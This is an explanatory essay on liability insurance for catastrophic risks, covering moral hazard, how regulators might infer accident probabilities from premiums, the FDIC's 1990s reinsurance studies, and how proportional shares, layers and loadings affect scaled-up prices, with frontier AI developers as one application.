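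When insurers can't observe care, either insurance or a minimum-assets rule can be better. Shavell gives an example of each, put here in thousands of dollars. In the example that favours insurance, everybody has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of harm, and care makes no difference. Two thirds of people would gain $5,000 from the activity and one third would gain $15,000. Expected harm is $10,000, so only those with the larger gain should take part. An assets rule must require $50,000 to deter the others, and this also excludes people with the larger gain who have less than $50,000. Full insurance costs $10,000, which deters everyone with the smaller gain and excludes those with the larger gain only if they have less than $10,000.

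In the other example, spending $2,490 on care cuts the chance of the accident from 15 to 10 per cent. Half the people have $50,000 and half have $20,000. Taking care saves the richer people an expected $2,500, so they do it, and an assets rule can admit them alone. No insurance requirement does as well. A low requirement lets in the poorer people, who take no care and do more expected harm than they gain. A requirement high enough to exclude them also forces the richer people to buy cover, and after paying the premium they have too little left to lose for care to be worthwhile. This result depends on the $10 difference between the expected saving and the cost of care, so it proves that compulsory insurance can be worse than an assets rule, but not that it usually is.

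Shavell considers banning liability insurance, which would leave people's own assets exposed and might make them more careful. A ban would have little effect on a judgment-proof firm that is indifferent to risk, since it would not buy insurance anyway.

### Net regulatory effect and net hazard effect

Trout treats moral hazard and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses as opposing forces. Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect if it leaves people safer than liability alone would, and a net hazard effect if it leaves them less safe.

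The invented firm has $15 million of expected harm a year without insurance. If insurance makes it careless enough to raise that to $18 million, and the insurer's inspections then reduce it to $13 million, there is a net regulatory effect worth $2 million a year. If the inspections reduce it only to $17 million, there is a net hazard effect. The inspections may still look like a success in that case because they prevent $1 million of harm, even though the insurance added $3 million.

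Trout argues that insurance can only have a net regulatory effect if something was already making the firm less careful than it should be. If the owners were perfectly rational and could pay for all the harm they caused, insurance would have nothing to correct. Insolvency is the standard example of something that makes firms less careful, but Trout lists several others.

### Other reasons for taking too little care

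Competition can make a firm neglect safety research, because the firm has to pay for the research up front and its rivals can often copy the results. An insurer that covers several rivals would save on claims from all of them, so it may find it worthwhile to fund research that no single firm would. But Trout concedes that if insurers only charged fair premiums, firms racing for a dominant position would face the same choice as before. To change that choice, insurers would also have to pay for research or refuse to cover firms below some standard.

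Financial trouble can also affect how much care a firm takes. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout discusses, owners of a failed firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If an accident is the main threat to the firm, this can make it very careful, perhaps too careful. If weak sales are the greater threat, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, and the firm takes even less care than the simple formula predicts. Evans and Gilpatric prefer asset requirements to insurance here. Trout replies that a higher asset requirement could push more struggling firms towards closure.

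Expected bailouts reduce what the owners think they can lose. If the owners of the $2 billion firm believe the government would save half their stake, the $5 billion accident costs them an expected $1 million a year instead of $2 million. An insured firm has to pay its premium every year, whether or not a rescue would come later. But the insurer might be counting on a rescue too, and Trout cites evidence that US government support for terrorism insurance made insurers less careful.

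Overconfidence lowers p, the accident probability that managers use to estimate the firm's losses. If they think the $5 billion accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance instead of 1 in 1,000, they will expect to lose only $0.2 million a year, and having more assets would not correct the mistake. People sometimes treat very small chances as zero, and Trout cites research that finds similar biases among managers, though older firms in industries that have already had disasters seem to do better. In the 2024 paper, Trout adds that the most successful AI developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they hold back least. An insurer would charge the firm a premium based on its own estimate of p instead of the managers'.

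That helps only if the insurer's guess is better. Trout thinks it is, partly because regulators make insurers prepare for rare disasters. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving a year's foreseeable losses, which means failing no more than once in 200 years. But the accidents in the example happen once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000, so an insurer with only a few such policies could pass that test without studying either risk very closely.

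Managers may also have left the firm before the accident happens. Someone who runs the firm for five years has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing the $5 billion accident, but the cost of preventing it appears in every year's accounts. The premium puts some of the expected loss in those accounts too.

All of these arguments are stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer even without liability. Shavell thinks insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are informed customers, and Trout also thinks insurers have less to correct in that case.

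The invented firm would pay 34 per cent of the expected harm only if courts held it liable for every accident it caused. If they held it liable for only half of them, it would pay 17 per cent.

The reason for requiring insurance also affects who should have to buy it. A company with $500 billion already has half of a trillion-dollar loss at stake, and $20 billion of insurance would raise that only to 52 per cent. Trout accepts that insurance does little to address insolvency for the largest AI companies, and relies on the other distortions to justify it. The usual law that Shavell describes would let such a company show that it has the money instead of buying insurance. If its managers underestimate the danger, they would go on doing so, because no insurer would assess the risk.

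## What a premium reveals about danger

A regulator could learn from what insurers charge. If an insurer with its own money at stake charges one laboratory three times as much as another for the same cover, the regulator has a reason to inspect the first laboratory before the second. The regulator might also try to estimate the chance of an accident from the price.

### From a price to a probability

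A premium consists of the expected payout, which is what the insurer expects to pay in claims in an average year, and the loading, which is the extra it charges for expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty. Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of cover for $1 million a year. If there is no loading and every accident uses up the whole policy, the insurer breaks even with one accident every 100 years, so the implied probability of an accident is 1 per cent a year. If half the premium is loading, the implied probability is 0.5 per cent.

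The implied probability is s × P / L, where P is the premium, L is the limit and s is the share of the premium that the insurer expects to pay out. Trout puts the usual target for that share at 40 to 60 per cent, though it varies with the type of business.

The premium and the limit are both public for American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) reports that each site must carry $500 million of private cover for harm to outsiders, and that a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for it on average. The premium is 0.22 per cent of the limit, which implies a probability of 1 in 455 a year before allowing for loading. If the insurers expect to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of the premium, the implied probability is between about 1 in 1,140 and 1 in 760 a year.

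Dividing the expected annual payout by the policy limit gives the chance of a full $500 million loss only if there are no smaller losses. Smaller losses do happen. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of cover then available. An expected payout of $550,000 a year could mean a 1 in 909 chance of losing the full $500 million, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the full amount and a 1 in 167 chance of a $50 million claim. The formula therefore gives the highest possible chance of a full loss and the lowest possible chance of any claim.

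Trout cites a 1981 study whose analysis of nuclear premiums suggested that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, which engineers prepared for the government in 1975, estimated a rate fifty times lower, once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth.

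The insurers' figure fits the years since then much less well. With 94 reactors operating, a 1 in 400 chance per reactor per year would mean a badly damaged core about every four years, but no American power plant has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. Plants may have become safer, or the premium may have contained more loading than the 1981 study allowed for. Either way, a regulator who still used 1 in 400 would greatly overestimate the danger.

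Insurers and engineers can also disagree because engineers estimate how often a core will be damaged, while liability insurers estimate what outsiders will claim. A damaged core inside an intact building may release very little radiation, but an evacuation still costs money. At Three Mile Island the insurers paid living expenses for families who left and lost wages for more than 600 people and families. The policy also covers accidents to nuclear fuel in transit, which don't involve the core. The insurers' payout is capped at $500 million, so they would pay no more for an accident that did $100 billion of harm than for one that did $500 million. A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of this cover, so no competitor will undercut it if it charges too much.

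### What insurers charge for not knowing

The loading is hardest to estimate when the probability itself is uncertain, which economists call ambiguity. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked insurance professionals to price the same risk with clear odds and with ambiguous ones.

One of their surveys went to underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies. Forty-three companies returned a total of 171 questionnaires. The underwriters were asked to price a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, which has an expected payout of $10,000, leaving out expenses and profit. In some versions all the experts agreed on the 1 per cent, while in others it was only a best estimate and the experts disagreed widely. The size of the loss was either certain or somewhere between nothing and $2 million.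 The average answers were as follows.

| | Everything known | Probability ambiguous | Size of loss uncertain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Ambiguity about the probability alone added 54 per cent to the premium for the tank and 19 per cent to the premium for the earthquake. A regulator who divided the highest tank premium by the size of the loss would get a probability of 3.2 per cent, more than three times the experts' best estimate. The lowest tank premium would give 1.75 per cent, which is still above that estimate.

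The surcharge can be much larger when many losses would happen together. In a separate survey, actuaries, who calculate expected claims, priced cover for 100,000 computers against a fault that had a 1 per cent chance of occurring and would cost $100 to repair. Ambiguity roughly doubled the typical price if the computers would fail independently, but multiplied it by about nine if either all or none would fail. That multiple was ten when the chance of failure was 1 in 1,000, and only two when it was 1 in 10. Of the 1,165 people surveyed, 463 replied, but only 14 to 22 of them priced each version of this example. Catastrophes are rare and produce their losses all at once, so they are likely to be the risks whose probability is most exaggerated by the price.

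Several people may also add a surcharge to the same premium. One actuary multiplied the premium for an ambiguous risk by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside it, and charged $43,750 instead of the $35,000 he or she would have charged under another version of the question. If an underwriter and a reinsurer each add another 25 per cent without knowing about the first surcharge, the final premium is nearly double the original $35,000. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries show underwriters their adjustments.

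Insurers sometimes refuse to set a premium at all. All six actuaries who refused to insure the risks described to them had received ambiguous versions. Only 9 per cent of the reinsurers who received a questionnaire returned a valid one, so the researchers also interviewed some. Reinsurers said they would probably charge more if experts disagreed about the odds, but would tend to refuse cover if they suspected an important fact was missing.

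*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 80 American insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, imagined insuring 1,000 homes against a flood, hurricane or fire that would cost $100,000 per damaged house. Two modelling firms estimated the odds. Either both gave 1 per cent, or both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, or one gave 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. On average, participants charged 25 per cent more for the range and 30 per cent more for the disagreement than they did when both firms gave 1 per cent. Median premiums rose by 50 to 92.5 per cent.

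Averaging the two estimates may explain part of this surcharge. The average of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, so an insurer indifferent to ambiguity might still charge 25 per cent more than for a risk of 1 per cent. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found a surcharge, but they put the averaged expected loss at $1,125 when it should be $1,250. The 1993 surveys avoid the averaging problem because the best estimate was the same in the clear and ambiguous versions of each question. The prices in all these studies were hypothetical, and an insurer facing real competitors might not be able to charge so much.

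### Whether expensive firms get into trouble

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders, employees or others sue the people who run a company. Canada has required public companies to disclose what they pay for it, which lets researchers check whether companies with high premiums are badly run.

In *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, Core (2000) studied the premiums of 110 Canadian companies for 1993 and 1994. He assessed their governance on nine measures, including how many outside directors the chief executive had appointed and how much of the vote insiders controlled. He also allowed for business risks such as the company's size, its financial performance and whether it was listed on an American exchange. A company whose governance was one standard deviation worse than average, which usually means worse than about five companies in six, paid roughly 32 per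 cent more. This was partly because badly governed companies bought more cover, but they still paid about 23 per cent more for the same coverage limit.

Core weighted the nine measures by how strongly they correlated with premiums in the same 110 companies, so the 32 per cent is probably somewhat too high. But he also checked the premiums against chief executives' pay. Earlier research had found that overpaying the chief executive, given the company's size and results, is a sign of weak governance. Companies that paid a lot for insurance relative to their business risk also tended to overpay their chief executives.

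A better test is whether higher premiums predict later trouble. Boyer and Stern (2014), in *D&O insurance and IPO performance*, studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Insurers had charged more per dollar of cover to companies whose shares then swung more in price and did badly in their first year. This is good evidence that the insurers had useful information about risk, although a falling share price doesn't always lead to a lawsuit.

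Boyer and Stern (2012), in *Is corporate governance risk valued?*, found that ordinary companies paid lower insurance premiums than income trusts, a riskier form of ownership. They call the premium an unbiased signal of governance risk because the insurer has a direct financial reason to assess that risk correctly. This incentive is a reason to trust the insurer's effort, but the premium still includes the loading.

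These insurers also have advantages that an insurer of catastrophes may lack. They get detailed applications, check managers' backgrounds and can refuse to pay if a company withheld relevant information. They see enough lawsuits to find out when their prices are wrong, whereas an insurer of virus laboratories might go decades without a major claim.

The closest test of whether premiums reflect catastrophic risk comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and can add a surcharge for a poor engineering rating. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a mostly private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. So the insurer's inspectors can probably tell better plants from worse ones, at least by other inspectors' standards. Accidents have been too rare to show whether plants with surcharges are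 more likely to have an accident.

### Why a higher price may not mean more danger

Premiums depend on the state of the insurance market as well as on the customer. Intelligent Insurer's *IPO revival reshapes pressures and opportunities for D&O insurers, says Howden Re* reports that rates for directors' and officers' cover had fallen for several years while insurers' exposure grew. A company could have paid less during that time even as it became more likely to be sued.

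Prices can also jump when insurers run short of capital. In the mid-1980s many American businesses faced steep increases in liability premiums or couldn't find cover at all. One explanation that Kunreuther and colleagues discuss is that large losses reduce how much cover insurers can credibly offer, so they raise prices, especially for the least certain risks. Trout describes an extreme case at Chicago's O'Hare Airport, where the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, insurers had typically included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. The old price had left out a real risk, and the new one reflected insurers' recent losses as well as the danger, which surely had not risen 275-fold in a day.

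Competition between insurers creates an error in the other direction, called the winner's curse. Suppose five insurers estimate the expected payout for a firm at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million, and the true figure is $10 million. If each charges what it expects to pay, the firm buys from the lowest bidder for $6 million. Another firm is just as dangerous but easier to understand, so its estimates run from $9 million to $11 million. It pays $9 million, so the first firm looks safer only because insurers understand it less well.

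Insurers know about the winner's curse and can protect themselves by charging more when they are unsure. In the 2024 paper, Trout cites this as a likely reason for the ambiguity surcharge. It's impossible to tell from the final price alone whether the surcharge cancels out the curse or is too large or too small.

A higher premium may simply reflect an organisation's size. An organisation with ten laboratories may pay five times as much as one with a single laboratory, although each of its laboratories is half as dangerous. Dividing the premium by the number of laboratories corrects for size, but it cannot reveal differences in risk that the insurer never looked for. Trout accepts that premiums for frontier AI developers may depend heavily on easily checked facts such as the company's size and the sectors that use its products. Such premiums could discourage the riskiest kinds of business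 without identifying the most careless company in each.

A high price may also mean that a firm is hard to assess. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) regards the surcharge for ambiguous AI risks as a useful "tax on opacity and misalignment". A developer could reduce its premium by letting evaluators see more. This incentive is sensible, but it makes the price harder to interpret. In the tank survey, underwriters charged about 1.75 times the expected payout when the odds were clear. At that rate, a firm with a well-established 1.5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss would pay about $26,000. A more secretive firm with a best estimate of 1 per cent would pay $27,000, so the regulator would see the more dangerous firm paying less.

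Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for AI catastrophes might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber insurance. If the premium covered only expected losses, it would imply a disaster that used up the whole policy every 10 to 17 years. Much of the premium is presumably an extra charge for insurers' uncertainty about the risk.

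Weil thinks the premium accurately reflects danger only for losses that the insurer could pay. The worst possible accidents barely affect it. If the invented firm's trillion-dollar accident became ten times as likely, the firm's expected harm would be seven times as high, but the premium for its $10 billion of cover, without loading, would rise only from $5.1 million to $6 million. That 18 per cent increase is smaller than the ambiguity surcharge in most of the survey results, so a regulator could easily mistake a sevenfold rise in expected harm for a change in the insurer's attitude to ambiguity.

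### Ranking firms and measuring danger

A regulator deciding which of 20 laboratories to inspect first needs only to rank them by risk. If the same insurer doubles every laboratory's premium to allow for uncertainty, the ranking stays the same. But the doubling also doubles the apparent risk, which matters when the regulator has to estimate the danger itself to decide whether an experiment is safe enough to allow.

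Premiums are more reliable for ranking firms by risk than for estimating how much risk each one poses, provided that the policies are comparable. The policies should cover the same year, have the same limit, deductible and exclusions, and ideally come from the same insurer or pool. The regulator also has to allow for how much work each firm does and how well the insurer understands that work. If one firm's premium doubles while the others stay the same, something about that firm has probably changed. If every firm's premium doubles, the regulator should first look for a change in the insurance market.

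Even when premiums rank laboratories well, they reflect only insured losses. A laboratory that rarely has small leaks but works on a much deadlier virus could have the lowest premium and the largest expected damages. To identify such a laboratory, the regulator would need the insurer's estimates for losses of different sizes, including those above the policy limit.

### What firms and insurers would have to disclose

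A regulator can learn from the premium only if it sees it. Otherwise, the insurer might still push the firm to be safer, but only the two of them would have the information. Core pointed out that American shareholders paid specialists to rate companies' governance from public records, while directors' and officers' insurers made similar judgments with private information. Canada's Ontario Securities Commission required companies to disclose their cover, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission did not.

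The premium alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous a firm's activity is. Core had to leave out 26 companies that had not disclosed their premium, or had disclosed it for only part of their cover. The NRC's public averages allow a rough estimate of the implied probability, but they do not identify which plants pay surcharges. A useful rule would require firms to disclose the premium, limit, deductible, exclusions and dates of every policy, along with the amount of activity it covers. They would also have to disclose who the insurer is and any other payments between them. Otherwise a firm that wanted to look safe could buy cover at a low premium from a captive insurer, or pay an outside insurer a separate fee for advice in exchange for a low premium.

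To estimate the danger, the regulator would also need the insurer's calculations. These should separate the expected payout from the loading and show any surcharge for ambiguity. They should also include the insurer's estimated chance of losses above several sizes, such as $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and how uncertain it is about each estimate. The regulator should also know about refusals, because a firm that four insurers turned down may still get an ordinary premium from a fifth.

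Some of this information could go to the regulator in confidence. Publishing it would let investors and researchers check the figures, but a firm's security weaknesses should not be public, and a published policy limit might encourage people to sue for that amount. Boyer found that compulsory disclosure in Canada had not been enough to control the moral hazard of directors' and officers' insurance, so somebody would still have to act on the information.

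Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He notes that American insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, so the duty would not be entirely new. Proving an assessment false could be difficult, because an accident can happen even if its chance really was 1 in 10,000. It would be easier to check whether the insurer gave the regulator the same estimate its underwriters used to set the price.

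## Scaling up the price of an insured slice

An insurer with a proportional share pays a fixed percentage of every loss, whatever its size. This gives it a financial reason to care whether an accident does $20 billion of harm or a trillion, which an insurer that covers only the first $10 billion doesn't have. The price of a proportional share is also easy to scale up. If insuring 1 per cent of a firm's losses costs $150,000 a year, insuring all of them should cost $15 million. In principle, a regulator could learn the price of a risk too large for any insurer to carry by asking one to insure a small percentage of it. The American government considered doing this for bank deposits, on and off, for more than a decade.

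### Ten per cent of a failed bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has insured deposits at American banks since the 1930s. When a bank fails, the FDIC pays the insured depositors, sells what the bank owned and covers the shortfall from a fund that banks pay into. For nearly sixty years the law made the FDIC charge every bank the same rate, so a bank paid nothing extra for taking more risk, and cautious banks subsidised reckless ones.

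Charging riskier banks more was the obvious remedy, but officials who set the wrong rate don't lose their own money. Private insurers would, but it was doubtful that anyone except the government could pay depositors in a severe crisis. Share and bond prices could also have helped set rates, but most banks had no publicly traded securities, and shareholders profit when risky investments succeed, while the FDIC does not.

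In February 1991, the Treasury proposed adding "just enough private reinsurance to serve as an overall price-indicator for the FDIC". According to the FDIC's *Private Reinsurance Feasibility Study* (1993), Congress then let the agency reinsure up to 10 per cent of its loss on any bank and base that bank's charge wholly or partly on the cost of the reinsurance. A Senate version of the bill would have made every bank with more than $1 billion in assets find a reinsurer for part of its risk or pay a higher rate. That would have come close to a partial insurance requirement, but the final law called for only a study and a demonstration.

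In the FDIC's worked example, a reinsurer agrees to bear 10 per cent of the loss if a particular bank fails, and the FDIC multiplies the reinsurer's premium by ten to price the whole risk. Suppose the reinsurer charges $200,000 a year for a bank with $1 billion of deposits. The whole risk is priced at $2 million, or 20 cents per $100 of deposits, and the FDIC charges the bank that rate. The FDIC's real rates at the time were 23 to 31 cents. Depositors can still rely on the government, but the price is based on what a reinsurer charges when its own money is at stake.

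### Why the prices would have been off

The FDIC did not expect to be able to scale up reinsurers' prices so simply. Reinsurers might want short contracts or ones they could easily cancel, while the FDIC insures a bank for as long as it stays open. A reinsurer that can drop a bank that gets into trouble can charge less than the FDIC should. Reinsurers might also want a deductible or a cap on their losses, and either would leave them with less risk than the FDIC has.

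Other differences would raise the price. The size of the loss depends partly on how well the FDIC sells a failed bank's assets, so reinsurers would charge for the risk that it sells them badly. The government may also want banks to keep lending to some part of the economy that a reinsurer would rather they avoided. Walker, in *Harnessing the Free Market*, a law review article on the plan, adds that reinsurers' prices would leave out the public cost of insuring the banking system as a whole.

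The FDIC still thought the prices could help it rank banks by risk and charge the riskier ones more, without copying the reinsurers' rates. Walker suggests it could instead use the prices only as a safety rating, alongside the ones its examiners already gave.

The FDIC considered using an auction to get a price for each bank. Every reinsurer would list the banks it was willing to cover and a rate for each, and the lowest bidder would cover the bank. But a reinsurer wouldn't know in advance which banks it would win, so it could end up with more risk than it could bear unless the FDIC let it state a maximum. It also couldn't plan a balanced mixture of banks, so it would probably bid higher. Auctioning banks in groups would solve this, but would give the FDIC only a price for the group. Another problem is the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder may be the one that underestimated the risk.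 If it underestimated the risk by half, multiplying its premium by ten would give half the right price for the whole risk.

The FDIC's proposed pilot used a share of 1 per cent, so the FDIC would have had to multiply the premium by 100. Contracts would last a year or two, and only the FDIC could cancel them. Reinsurers could not tell banks how to behave, because the FDIC wanted only prices from them. It mailed the plan to every insured bank and to a selection of insurers and brokers, and received 35 letters, only two of them from insurance companies. Eleven respondents saw merit in the idea, while 14 opposed it or had serious reservations. A second round brought 16 letters, none of them from an insurer.

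The FDIC told Congress that nothing in the letters showed that private reinsurance was infeasible, and that it would keep working on the pilot. But American Banker's *Tracking too costly, FDIC finds* reported that the agency had dismissed the idea for now. The newspaper later reported that the subject was largely dropped after that.

### What reinsurers were willing to sell in 2001

In November 2000, the FDIC hired a consultancy, MMC Enterprise Risk, to survey the market again. The resulting *Reinsurance Feasibility Study* (2001) cost the FDIC $300,000, according to American Banker. MMC belonged to the same group as Guy Carpenter, a large reinsurance broker, so it had some interest in finding that a deal was possible. It approached 28 reinsurers, including the leaders in insuring credit risk, and 21 replied.

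They were much more interested than in 1993. Together they might provide over $5 billion of cover, but only for losses above a very large deductible. To offer that much, they wanted the risk to merit one of the two highest credit ratings, which meant roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of any loss over three to five years. On a proportional basis, they would probably provide no more than $100 million in total.

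Reinsurers told MMC that they could not judge banks one at a time. Only the largest 100 to 200 banks published a lot of information and had actively traded debt. The reinsurers thought the FDIC could better judge the almost 10,000 smaller banks, partly because it had examiners' ratings, which predicted failures better than financial data alone and which it couldn't share. They were willing to price the whole portfolio, or segments of it grouped by risk. They also wanted the largest banks left out or limited, so that no single failure would lead to a claim. This would have removed from the coverage the individual failures that could hurt the deposit insurance fund most.

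This was awkward, as MMC Enterprise Risk explains elsewhere in the study, because proportional reinsurance is the usual choice for checking whether an insurer's prices are adequate. A reinsurer that shares the premiums and the losses will refuse the deal if it thinks the premiums are too low. A reinsurer covering only a layer (a band of loss, such as the part between $30 billion and $32 billion) can ignore those premiums and set its own price for the layer. MMC still recommended a pilot of layers totaling $1 billion to $2 billion above a large deductible, because reinsurers would sell that coverage.

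The $100 million figure may understate what reinsurers would have sold at their own price. MMC had in mind a contract in which reinsurers took a percentage of the FDIC's losses in return for the same percentage of the premiums the FDIC charged banks. But the deposit insurance funds were above their legal target, and about 93 per cent of insured institutions were paying nothing. Reinsurers had good reason to decline 1 per cent of the losses when 1 per cent of the premiums was so little. Under the 1993 plan, they would have set their own premium, though they would still have had to judge individual banks.

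The FDIC does not appear to have gone ahead with the pilot. Sheehan (2003) wrote in *Catastrophe Securities and the Market Sharing of Deposit Insurance Risk* that the FDIC was exploring a limited reinsurance programme. The FDIC's annual report for that year listed reinsurance as a capability it might build later, subject to a yearly review. In *Pricing Reinsurance Contracts on FDIC Losses*, Madan and Ünal (2008) were still working out the price of cover that a reinsurer "might sell" to the FDIC. By then the FDIC needed outside prices less. It had been charging riskier banks more since 1993, and the FDIC's *Privatizing Deposit Insurance* explains that a 2005 law let it keep doing so no matter how much money its fund held.

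### A share and a layer of the same firm

The form of the cover matters, as the example of the invented firm shows. Its possible $5 billion and $1 trillion accidents add up to $15 million of expected harm a year. The table compares three kinds of cover for the firm: a 1 per cent share of its losses, a layer covering the first $10 billion, and a 1 per cent share that stops paying at $1 billion. The premiums include no loading.

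| | 1% share | First $10 billion | 1% share, capped at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout for the $5 billion accident | $50 million | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Payout for the $1 trillion accident | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Annual premium | $0.15 million | $5.1 million | $0.06 million |
| Premium times 100 | $15 million | $510 million | $6 million |
| Annual premium if the larger accident becomes ten times as likely | $1.05 million | $6 million | $0.15 million |

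The full share and the layer can each cost the insurer $10 billion, so they may need the same amount of capital, but only the share's premium can be scaled up to give the expected harm. Multiplying the layer's premium by 100, because $10 billion is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, gives a figure 34 times too high. The correct multiplier would be about 2.9, but a regulator would already need to know the expected harm to calculate it. When the larger accident becomes ten times as likely, the share's premium rises sevenfold, in line with expected harm, while the layer's premium rises only slightly.

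The shape of the slice therefore matters as much as its size, and in 2001 reinsurers were least willing to take the shape whose price can be scaled up. They also tend to want a ceiling on any share they take. Several of the letters to the FDIC in 1993 asked for one, because insurance regulators limit how much of its capital an insurer can expose to a single risk. In the table, a $1 billion ceiling reduces the capital needed by 90 per cent, but it also lowers the scaled-up price to 40 per cent of the true expected harm.

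Layers can still be informative if an insurer prices enough of them. If H is the harm done in a year, expected harm is the chance that H exceeds each amount x, added up over every possible amount:

E[H] = ∫₀^∞ P(H > x) dx

The fair premium for a layer from a to b is the part of this total between a and b, while the fair premium for a share is a fixed percentage of the total. The fair premium for a thin layer therefore gives the probability that harm reaches that level. Cover for the firm's harm between $500 billion and $501 billion would have a fair price of $10,000 a year, implying a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident at least that large. It would need only $1 billion of capital, a tenth of what the 1 per cent share needs. If prices were fair, a regulator could work out the risk from a few thin layers at different levels of harm, provided it knew roughly how the probability changed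 between them.

### Multiplying the loading

Real prices include more than the expected payout, and scaling up multiplies everything in them. Suppose an insurer takes a share q of expected harm E. It also spends a fixed amount F on studying and administering the risk, and charges c a year for each dollar of the capital K that it could lose. The premium and the scaled-up price are:

Premium = qE + F + cK

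Premium ÷ q = E + F/q + cK/q

The fixed cost adds more to the scaled-up price as the insured share gets smaller. MMC estimated that an analysis of the FDIC's risk might cost $500,000. If an insurer spent that much on the invented firm and recovered it from one year's premium for a 1 per cent share, the scaled-up price would rise by $50 million, more than three times the expected harm. A regulator can avoid this by paying for the analysis separately, as reinsurers wanted the FDIC to do. It could also ask insurers to itemise their quotes, which a trade group suggested in 1993.

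The charge for capital is harder to remove, because it makes up a larger share of the price as a loss becomes less likely. For a layer with an expected annual loss of 1 per cent of its limit, MMC Enterprise Risk thought reinsurers would charge at least 2 per cent of the limit, and probably closer to 4. For a layer with an expected loss well below 0.01 per cent, it thought they would charge about 0.2 per cent, more than 20 times the expected payout.

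Insurance against natural disasters follows the same pattern. Sheehan gives the example of the California Earthquake Authority, which in 1996 bought $1.05 billion of reinsurance for $113 million a year, 6.3 times the expected loss. Around that time, the layers of disaster cover least likely to pay out cost more than 25 times the expected loss. Sheehan warns that expected losses from such rare events may be underestimated, which would make the true multiples smaller.

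If insurers charged the invented firm 0.2 per cent of the most they could lose, the 1 per cent share would cost $20 million a year instead of $0.15 million. Multiplied by 100, that is $2 billion, about 130 times the expected harm. The first $10 billion layer has the same amount at stake, so it might also cost $20 million, and the large difference between the two fair prices would disappear. The layer from $500 billion to $501 billion would cost $2 million. A regulator who treated that price as the expected loss would think a $500 billion accident had a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100,000.

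Taking a smaller share doesn't solve the problem. Halving the share halves both the expected payout and the capital at stake, so the capital charge distorts the scaled-up price as much as before, while the distortion from fixed costs doubles. An insurer with $100 million to lose, the most MMC thought reinsurers would put up on a proportional basis, could take only 0.01 per cent of the hypothetical firm's losses. The fair premium would be $1,500 a year, which is too little for any underwriter to study a trillion-dollar accident. The regulator would also have to multiply the price, and any error in it, by 10,000.

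### Accidents with other causes

A proportional share gives the insurer a reason to think about the worst accidents but no evidence about them. An underwriter can extrapolate from experience of small losses. This works reasonably well if large accidents have the same causes as small ones, as when a leaking drain might release a little virus or a lot, but badly if the causes differ. Years of banks failing one at a time through bad management are little help in estimating the chance that hundreds will fail together when property prices collapse. One reinsurer who might have led the FDIC deal told MMC that banking and its regulation had changed so much since the last crisis that past failures were of limited use.

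An insurer that covers only a layer of the first few billion dollars has little reason to ask about larger accidents. One that covers a share does have a reason to ask, but it may never find out that its answer was wrong. Suppose an underwriter ignores the trillion-dollar accident and charges $50,000 for the 1 per cent share. The scaled-up price is then $5 million, a third of the true expected harm, and the chance that the accident will happen and expose the mistake during a 30-year career is about 1 in 3,300.

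In finance, investors and insurers made this kind of mistake even though they had money at stake. MMC's benchmark for its most remote layer was the safest slices of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts divided into layers. Investors were then paying 8 or 9 cents a year to protect each $100 of these slices. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, similar slices of newer bundles built from mortgages lost enormous sums. Bond insurers had guaranteed many of them. One of these insurers was Ambac, which MMC had listed among the main companies in the credit reinsurance market. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

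## Charging expected damages directly

A public body could also estimate a firm's expected damages and charge the firm that amount every year, without involving an insurer. Nobody would have to prove fault after an accident, because the firm would pay the same whether or not one happened.

Economists would call this fee a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which makes people pay for the harm they do to others. The usual example is a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide a power station emits. Unlike those emissions, a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster can't be measured, so the fee is only as accurate as the estimate it is based on. In return for the fee, the government can also promise to pay for the accident.

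The invented firm shows why such a fee is attractive. It has $15 million of expected damages a year, and its $10 billion policy covers $5.1 million of that. The policy leaves out $990 billion of the trillion-dollar accident, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year:

$990 billion × 1/100,000 = $9.9 million

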